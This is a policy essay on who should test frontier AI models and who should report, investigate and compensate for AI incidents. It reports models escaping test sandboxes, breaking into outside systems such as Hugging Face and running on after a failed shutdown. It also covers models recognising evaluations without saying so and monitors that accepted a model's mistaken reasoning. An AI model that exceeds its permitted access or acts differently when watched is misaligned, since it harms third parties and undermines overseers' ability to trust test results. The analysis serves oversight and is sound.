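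The developer's conflict of interest matters a lot in the second step, because an attack would mostly harm people outside the company, while the company would bear the whole cost of a delayed release. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the developer's test. The study therefore concludes that public bodies should develop the test themselves.

If the government wants to know whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public, testers can use a human-uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. This requires experts in biology, but probably no classified information and little special access. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several outside organisations to develop such tests, and possibly requiring developers to build some that others can verify.

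The two tests concern the same danger but lead to different answers, so biological weapons are not simply a matter for the state. A government that kept all this work secret would lose the help of many capable biologists.

Who should test a model can also depend on whether the developer plans to release its weights openly. Criminals could retrain their own copies of an open-weight model, so testers need enough access to try retraining it too. Thurnherr and colleagues add that it may be wise to test some closed models this way, because someone could steal or leak their trained parameters.

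The study's main weakness is that it gives no rule for which criterion takes priority when two conflict. Urgency is a reason to give the work to whoever can do it fastest, which will often be the developer, while severity is a reason to give it to a public body, and many of the worst dangers are both urgent and severe. A sensible compromise would be to use the developer's test at first, under outside review, while a government institute builds its own. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that their framework is not detailed enough to settle every case, and nobody has yet shown that governments that follow it get better tests.

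Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, using measurements that the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that whoever defines that benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. It accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants the methods published and validated by independent experts, with CAISI having the final say on their content.

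### Government testers and their access

Most rules still let companies test their own models. Of the 136 provisions in the survey of twenty jurisdictions, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing both. Independent checks usually happen at certification rather than during development.

AISI is the main exception. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests models before and after release and works closely with government experts on cyber security and defence science. Developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI is therefore independent and has secret information and some inside knowledge, but it has no authority to make developers hand over a model.

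In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw them. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies".

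Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model. The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI has since tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Decisions in Washington ended and then restored Britain's access, without any change in British law.

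A British law could require a developer to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to disobey its own government. A more realistic remedy is an agreement between the two governments on when each can test a model. Without one, Britain depends partly on American goodwill to carry out its duty to protect people.

In the United States, CAISI leads the testing, which is voluntary for developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government so that CAISI could assess their capabilities and security before release, as giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. OpenAI's blueprint says developers have worked with CAISI on such tests before.

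President Trump's executive order allows 30 days for testing. That may be enough to run an existing set of automated tests, but it is probably too short for a human-uplift study if the testers still have to recruit people, watch them work and analyse the results. Governments could start sooner by testing earlier versions during training, but they would then have to check that the final version behaves the same way.

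Staffing may be an even bigger constraint. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks computing power for tests is comparatively cheap, and matching the industry's salaries and setting up secure facilities for classified work are harder problems. CAISI would have to hire people from the developers it tests, because few others have the skills, and some would later go back. The institute recommends rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period between jobs, which OpenAI's blueprint does not mention.

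Government testers can also make serious mistakes. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls on internet access and arranging to monitor tests as they run.

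The pause was the right decision, but for weeks it stopped one of the world's leading testers from doing some of its most important work. If only one body had been able to run these tests, developers would have had to wait or release models without them. This is a good reason to have more than one qualified tester.

### What an outside evaluator would need to see

Private evaluators could provide some of that extra capacity, but developers control what evaluators can see. Evaluation requires data, logs and access to models, which frontier companies mostly keep to themselves, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Deployers have the same problem. A hospital may want to test a product with its own staff and records, but it rarely has the information about the underlying model needed to do this well.

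*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for private checks. Most outside assessments today rely on public information. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how well it protects its data, and how it makes decisions about safety.

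They define four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
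- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

A company could mislead an auditor at level 1, much as Arconic misled its certifier before the Grenfell fire. A clean level 1 report therefore means the auditor found no serious problem in what the company showed it, so a government should not treat the report as proof that the model is safe.

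Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's inner workings, its training process, the company's use of computing power, and records of its decisions. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and a stolen model would itself be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise information too sensitive to share.

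An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Under the proposal, each finding would include the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. This is a considerable improvement on a yearly report, whose good results a company could keep citing after changing the model.

Even the prospect of outside scrutiny can help a developer find problems. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of earlier tests and found three such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found a fourth while collecting records to share with METR, an independent evaluator, when it noticed some that its search had missed. Anthropic might not have found that case if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review.

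The same incidents show that outside testers can be careless too. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. An approved list of auditors would therefore need a way to remove those who do poor work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

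The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a new auditing industry is necessary. Governments usually accredit private assessors when there are too many companies for their own staff to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could probably start sooner, have better access to classified information, and avoid depending on the companies for income. But Brundage and colleagues worry that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and flexibility to do this work. Some contributors to their paper work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for audits.

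The institute is right that five companies do not need dozens of auditors, but each company releases many models and uses others internally, so the number of tests will grow faster than the number of developers. Government staff should probably run the tests that involve secrets or risks of mass casualties, while outside evaluators do most of the rest and repeat some of the government's unclassified tests.

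Governments can help outside evaluators without covering all their costs. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes like AISI negotiate access to models for them, which would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient evaluator with better access. They also suggest requiring developers to register certain safety tests before running them. If a developer registered ten tests and published nine results, others would know to ask about the missing one.

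### The dispute over who is independent

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives thought the best-known evaluators were too close to the leading developers to be independent enough. Critics also pointed to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about catastrophe from AI.

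METR drew particular attention because it had investigated OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. People in the industry added that AI research is a small field and that developers' former employees are well placed to judge what models can do.

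These complaints concern different kinds of bias. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to find too little danger, while one that believes AI could end humanity may be inclined to find too much. A marriage or a recent job can bias someone in either direction, and the usual remedy is to disclose the tie and give the case to a colleague. METR's reply addresses the funding and partly the timing, but a rule on such ties would have been better than an explanation afterwards.

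Beliefs are harder to deal with, since anyone who knows enough to test a frontier model probably has opinions about AI. Excluding people who worry about it would leave the testing to those who don't, which would not be neutral. It makes more sense to judge evaluators by their methods and to have people with different views repeat the most important tests.

Testing by contractors or by the AI companies themselves also has problems. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients, but its head of AI complained that many existing evaluations measure only performance. A White House official said the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, objected that the companies' efforts still depend on their goodwill.

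### How to read a result

Suppose a human-uplift study gives two groups of 100 untrained people a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. In the group without the model 8 people succeed, and in the group with it 12 do. The developer could call this a small rise of four percentage points, and a critic could call it a 50% increase. A statistician would add that a difference this small might be due to chance. A government expert with access to secret intelligence might know that this step has never stopped attackers.

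All four could be right, so a test result does not settle how dangerous a model is. Someone independent should interpret the result, with advice from people who know the model and people who know the threat. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions, which seems a good rule for government tests too.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, but that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may be more aware that they are being tested, in which case they may behave well only when they suspect a test. The public knows about this disagreement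 because AISI, a government body, did its own analysis and published it.

### Models that recognise a test

This problem affects every tester, public or private. When AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. AISI reported the figure on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

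The 96% figure counts runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested, not runs in which it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to counting changes in behavior, because it includes only cases in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good test result.

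Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as one limit of its assessment, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test but behave differently after release, and that this may become harder to detect as models improve.

Models also don't always disclose that they have identified a test. In earlier AISI testing, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. An evaluator who can only exchange messages with a model could therefore miss most of these cases. This strengthens the case for giving independent testers access to a model's inner workings, though even that may not reveal everything.

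When a model recognises a test, its good results are less reliable than its bad ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it attacked were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe nothing is real. Otherwise, a developer could explain away almost any failure by saying the model knew it was being tested.

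### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

The decision to release a model most needs public authority, yet it is where governments' role is least clear. In Britain, a developer that disagrees with AISI can release its model anyway. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the US administration moved from export controls in June to dictating by July which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But in September a White House official told Axios that companies that feel the situation is dire have every ability to "throttle their models". A developer could hardly predict from this what would happen if it disagreed with the government about a test.

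OpenAI's blueprint would make the process more predictable by requiring CAISI's test. But a developer could still release a model against CAISI's advice, or before the test was finished if the deadline had passed.

The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that publishing the findings, combined with liability for severe harm, could work for most risks. It considers this combination weakest for catastrophes, because a court case cannot undo a pandemic.

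The deadline also means the test would protect people least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each of which needs four weeks to test a model, and the law gives CAISI 30 days. If five developers submit models at the start of the same month, three of the models can go on sale untested. This could happen without planning, since competitors often release models close together. A developer that expected a bad result could also choose to submit in a busy month.

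More money for CAISI would help, but the law could also change what happens when CAISI runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release the model. That is a better rule, especially for open-weight models. For a model on the developer's own servers, the law could allow release to a small number of customers while CAISI finishes its work.

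There are reasonable arguments against giving a testing body the power to block a model. The institute recognises that OpenAI's design avoids making a single government censor responsible for every release, a legitimate aim in a free society. Developers may also share more with a tester that can't punish them. AISI has had access to many models, perhaps partly because it is not a regulator.

Both concerns are good reasons to separate the tester from the official who makes the decision. AISI or CAISI could run the test and publish as much of the result as is safe, while a regulator or minister decides whether to stop the release, gives reasons, and answers to the courts. Voters could then hold someone responsible for the final decision, and the testers would have less reason to soften a finding because of its possible consequences. Developers might still become more guarded, so the law would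 have to require them to provide access.

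## Who should report, contain and repair harm from incidents

Testing can itself cause harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts, so readers can follow an incident from the first warning to the repair of the damage. Both companies had an interest in looking careful, so their accounts are most convincing where they are unflattering.

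| Stage | Who can usually act first | Who should have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or the victim | The developer |
| Report | Whoever notices | The developer, to a public body |
| Containment | The developer on its servers, the victim on its own | The developer at once; the state if the developer does not |
| Warning others | The developer, which holds the records | The developer for victims; a public body for the rest of the industry |
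| Investigation | The developer | An independent public body in severe cases |
| Remedy | The developer | The developer, with the state providing courts and a fallback |

### Who noticed, and when

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, when the company still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover on 20 July that its models were responsible. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) announced it on 21 July.

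OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. According to its later technical report, an internal team saw a model using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that models had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but models reached the internet again the next day.

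OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the significance of the models' behaviour was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. Boeing's simulator result likewise never reached the people who most needed it.

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, only after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found the fourth break-in, which had happened in January. Anthropic was quick to disclose what it found, but it took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins.

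Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August, the third from a developer within weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The company blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner, as Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Even if that mistake explains the break-in, a developer that gives a dangerous model to a contractor still has to check that the contractor can contain it.

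No public body discovered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and it is hard to see how one could have. Officials do not watch developers' tests, and victims may not recognise an attack or know where it came from. Developers must therefore be mainly responsible for detecting incidents, and they should monitor dangerous tests as they run instead of searching the records months later.

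When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old records, those that can block a model's actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the target was simulated. A developer that relies on a single monitor could therefore miss an incident if the monitor repeats the model's mistake.

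### What the law counts as an incident

Under California's SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
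- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, compared this definition with the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that the first three categories do not apply and that the fourth is doubtful. It called the law's threshold for catastrophe "an exceptionally high bar" for a reporting duty that imposes little burden. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

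The definition's main fault is that three of its four categories require someone to have already been harmed. To prevent disasters, a state needs to hear when a model could have caused one. OpenAI seems to agree, at least in part. After the hack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted his stronger original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

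When SB 53 applies, a developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office reports to the governor and the legislature but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

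The reporting deadline can matter as much as the definition of an incident. If OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June within 15 days, the deadline would have been 12 July, when its models were already inside Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, eight days before the models reached the internet again. An early report would have helped only if somebody had read and understood it, but a report filed on the 15th day could have been too late even if somebody had understood it immediately.

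California does have one reporting channel that covers models in testing. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could alert officials to a growing danger, but they will omit any danger the developer's own assessment missed.

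The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable models must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

This definition fits frontier models badly. It was written for AI systems, such as a medical device or a hiring tool, where a fault usually harms someone identifiable. A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers may cause none of the listed harms. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never intended to release.

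The EU's code of practice is more useful because it gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. But the code is voluntary, so developers can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, and it cannot extend the EU's AI Act to cases the Act leaves out.

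A better definition would start from what the model did. A developer would have to report whenever a model left its test environment, entered a system it had no permission to use, or disabled the monitoring meant to control it, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic's wider search suggests that the number of reports should be manageable if developers do the sorting, despite the usual objection that officials would receive too many trivial ones. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, and a first filter picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2%, for a closer look. That second look found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Officials would still need to check samples of the records that developers had excluded.

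Employees also need to be willing to report mistakes. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that they report promptly. AI developers could have a similar channel, with penalties for concealing an incident but not for admitting one. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This is a good start, but the company still decides what outsiders learn.

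### Warning the people at risk

The developer is usually the only party that can tell victims what happened, because its records show which systems the model entered. OpenAI says it told the owners of other affected services directly and reported the flaws its models had exploited to the software's maker. Anthropic took longer to reach one of its three victims. A public body with an up-to-date list of security contacts could have made that victim easier to reach.

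Developers can be slow to warn people when the decision is theirs alone. In *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, Collins (2026) accuses OpenAI of keeping quiet about another affected site. A developer may have good reasons to delay a public announcement, for example while other attackers could still exploit a software flaw. Those reasons rarely apply to a private warning to the victim, who may need to change passwords that day. The law should therefore set a much shorter deadline for telling victims than for telling the public.

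Other developers need warnings too. Anthropic's search, which uncovered break-ins going back to January, began because OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own incident. If OpenAI had kept it private, the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked might still not know. A public body that received confidential reports could ask every developer to look for the same problem within days, without publishing the technical details. A company could not do this as effectively, because its competitors have no duty to answer its questions.

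Victims may also need help from developers to defend themselves. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders. Developers would do better to approve hospitals, banks and other likely targets for such programmes before an attack, since victims have little time to apply during one.

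### Who can order a halt

A developer has the most to lose from stopping its own work, and it can also misjudge the danger. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, they probably made an honest mistake. But no official would have had the power to correct it even if OpenAI had reported the alert at once. If a state can stop a dangerous test only when the developer agrees, its protection depends on the developer's judgement, which may be wrong.

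Most existing powers to stop a model apply to its sale or release. Neither the European Commission's power to withdraw a model nor the export controls that the United States used in June would suit a prototype attacking outsiders from a developer's own test environment. A useful power to halt a model would also have to cover training, testing and internal use.

The main argument against such a power is that only the developer can act within minutes. An incident on 20 September supports this. An OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An official would have needed time to receive the report, understand it and find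 the right person to call.

These models work so fast that even a few hours' delay in stopping one matters. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events over a weekend, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over two days. At that rate, a model left running for another two and a half hours could produce nearly 900 more.

The argument shows that an official should not be the first line of defence, but not that the state can do without the power. The September incident also weakens confidence that the developer can act quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* likewise reports that the company's "kill switch" failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training, for the second time since the Hugging Face attack. Pausing was responsible, but nobody could have made the company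 do it.

To ensure that developers can act quickly, the law could require each one to maintain a working shutdown mechanism, test it regularly in front of an outsider, and stop a model that leaves its test environment before investigating. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that an earlier draft of SB 53, a newer bill, only required them to disclose whether they had this ability.

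The state's power would matter most in the decision to restart testing. OpenAI discovered the compromised service on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Two days was enough time for an official with technical advisers to ask what had changed and to refuse permission if the answer was poor. The official might still have given permission, since OpenAI's own leaders had not understood the problem, but someone with no stake in the research schedule would at least have had to ask.

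Wrongly halting a test does less harm than wrongly halting a product that millions of people use, so the state can reasonably have more freedom to halt tests. It should still have to give reasons and let a court review the order, as it should when it blocks a release.

### Who should investigate

Developers have to begin the investigation because they hold the records and need to repair the fault, but their first explanation may be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. It deserves credit for the correction, but lawmakers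 who had acted on the first account would have addressed the network settings and paid less attention to the models.

Both companies brought in outside organisations. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But an investigator who needs the developer's consent cannot insist on staying when the findings become embarrassing, and a developer with more to hide can choose not to bring in an investigator at all.

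In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates every civil accident in the country. It can compel companies to hand over evidence, and it publishes its findings and recommendations, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could freely criticise the department, including the Federal Aviation Administration.

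About a month after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the NTSB published a preliminary report, which found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. The public got this account without having to wait for Boeing to explain itself or for the FAA to review its own certification of the aircraft.

A board investigating AI incidents would need to be independent of government testers. AISI was running the test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 harmed outsiders, so it should not be the only public body to judge what went wrong. The board could borrow specialists from AISI, CAISI and the developers, as the NTSB asks manufacturers to take part in its investigations. The NTSB leads those investigations and excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers.

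There are good objections to copying the NTSB. The evidence of an AI incident is mostly records on the developer's servers rather than wreckage, so the law would have to forbid developers from deleting them. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period, so preliminary findings within 30 days would be more useful than a perfect report. OpenAI alone disclosed six more incidents in September, so the board would have to concentrate on severe cases and on minor ones that reveal a new kind of failure.

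It is harder to reconcile learning from incidents with compensating their victims. American courts cannot admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak openly to investigators. But victims of an AI incident would have much less evidence of their own than victims of a plane crash. A reasonable compromise would keep investigators' conclusions and confidential interviews out of court but give victims the factual records they need.

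Legislators have started to fill the gap with their own investigations. In September OpenAI faced a Republican-led Senate investigation (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*), and senators from both parties sent it questions. House Democrats also plan to investigate AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The House inquiry into the 737 MAX shows how much such investigations can uncover. But legislators choose their cases partly for political reasons, and they lack permanent staff who can reconstruct what a model did.

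### Compensation for victims

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were under the companies' control when the models broke into other systems, so the companies caused the harm themselves and should help remedy it under Principle 22 of the Guiding Principles. Both companies helped victims investigate and repair the damage, which is part of a remedy. Victims may also have lost money, and national law determines whether they can recover it.

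The victim's most obvious claim is negligence. It has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and thereby caused its loss. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue despite a warning would probably be useful evidence. The company could answer that its models used previously unknown software flaws that no reasonable developer would have expected. In many American states, negligence law also does not usually compensate purely financial losses, which could exclude much of a hacked business's loss.

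Other laws may not help much. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access, and the developers did not intend their models to attack anyone. Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether this law, consumer protection rules or a new statute should apply. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) finds no clear answer under existing law.

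Strict liability would make the developer pay for certain kinds of harm even if it had been careful. A model bill proposed this for AI in July 2026, and courts have long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives. Strict liability suits these incidents fairly well because the victim would not have to find out what the developer's staff knew, and the developer would have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no court has yet required it.

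Critics can object that strict liability punishes careful and careless developers alike. A more serious objection is that a company facing automatic liability might search its old records less eagerly than Anthropic did. A law could address this by reducing fines, though not compensation, for developers that report promptly, and by making it much more expensive to conceal an incident than to disclose it.

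The European Union already has strict liability for defective products. Its revised rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under them, so they would not have helped Hugging Face, and they do not cover prototypes that never reach the market.

### When the developer cannot pay

Liability also works less well when an accident could cause more harm than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on better isolation for its tests and so reduce the chance of a $400 million accident from 5% to 1%. This would prevent $16 million of expected harm, so a company that expected to pay for all of it would buy the isolation. But a company with only $100 million could lose no more than that, so the isolation would reduce its expected losses by only $4 million. Its owners would save money by not buying it, which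 would leave the public at the higher risk.

Even the largest developers, which are worth far more than $100 million, could not be relied on to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Much of their value depends on investors' expectations, which a catastrophe would probably destroy just as victims made their claims, and no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic even if it kept its value.

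The American nuclear industry is a partial model for compensating victims of AI accidents. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a common pool. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress has to decide what else to do for the victims. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety. It would also need a public guarantee, because there are only a few frontier developers and one accident could ruin several of them.

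An AI company can fail long before any catastrophe. Character.AI, an AI companion service, was once worth more than $1 billion. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users when it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

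Bankruptcy makes it harder for victims to get a remedy from the company. American law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, and people with injury claims usually have to wait until secured lenders have been paid. A bid of $32 million is about 3% of what the company was once worth. Compulsory insurance, bought while the company was financially healthy, would have given victims another source of money.

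The state still has work to do after such a failure. In November, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* that 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. Character.AI says that the service will keep running and that users' data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Officials and the court have to make sure that this happens, because the old company may soon have neither the staff nor the money to do it.

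A frontier developer's bankruptcy would raise a more dangerous version of the same problem. Its trained models might be its most valuable assets, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, whatever that bidder's safety record. The staff who monitored the models might already have left. A government should therefore decide in advance who would guard the models, who could buy them, and which safety duties the buyer would inherit. It should also require developers to set aside enough money to secure the models until they are sold, or to delete them.

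## Who should watch how released models are used

A released model can do harm for months without causing anything that looks like an incident. When a fraudster uses one to write more convincing letters, for example, the model doesn't break out of a test environment or set off an alarm. Noticing the fraud requires connecting activity on the developer's servers with what happens to the victims, and usually no single organisation can see both.

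### What each party can see

| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls | Requests and answers across many products | What people do with the answers |
| Deployer | Its own users, their purposes and their complaints | Other deployers' users; how the model works inside |
| State | Crime reports, health records, market data and intelligence | Most conversations; which model, if any, played a part |

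None of them can see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

Even a developer that hosts its own model has an incomplete view of how it is used. Some business contracts limit what the developer may store. Anthropic (2026) says its detection of child abuse images covers its first-party services, so products other companies build on its models may depend on those companies' own checks.

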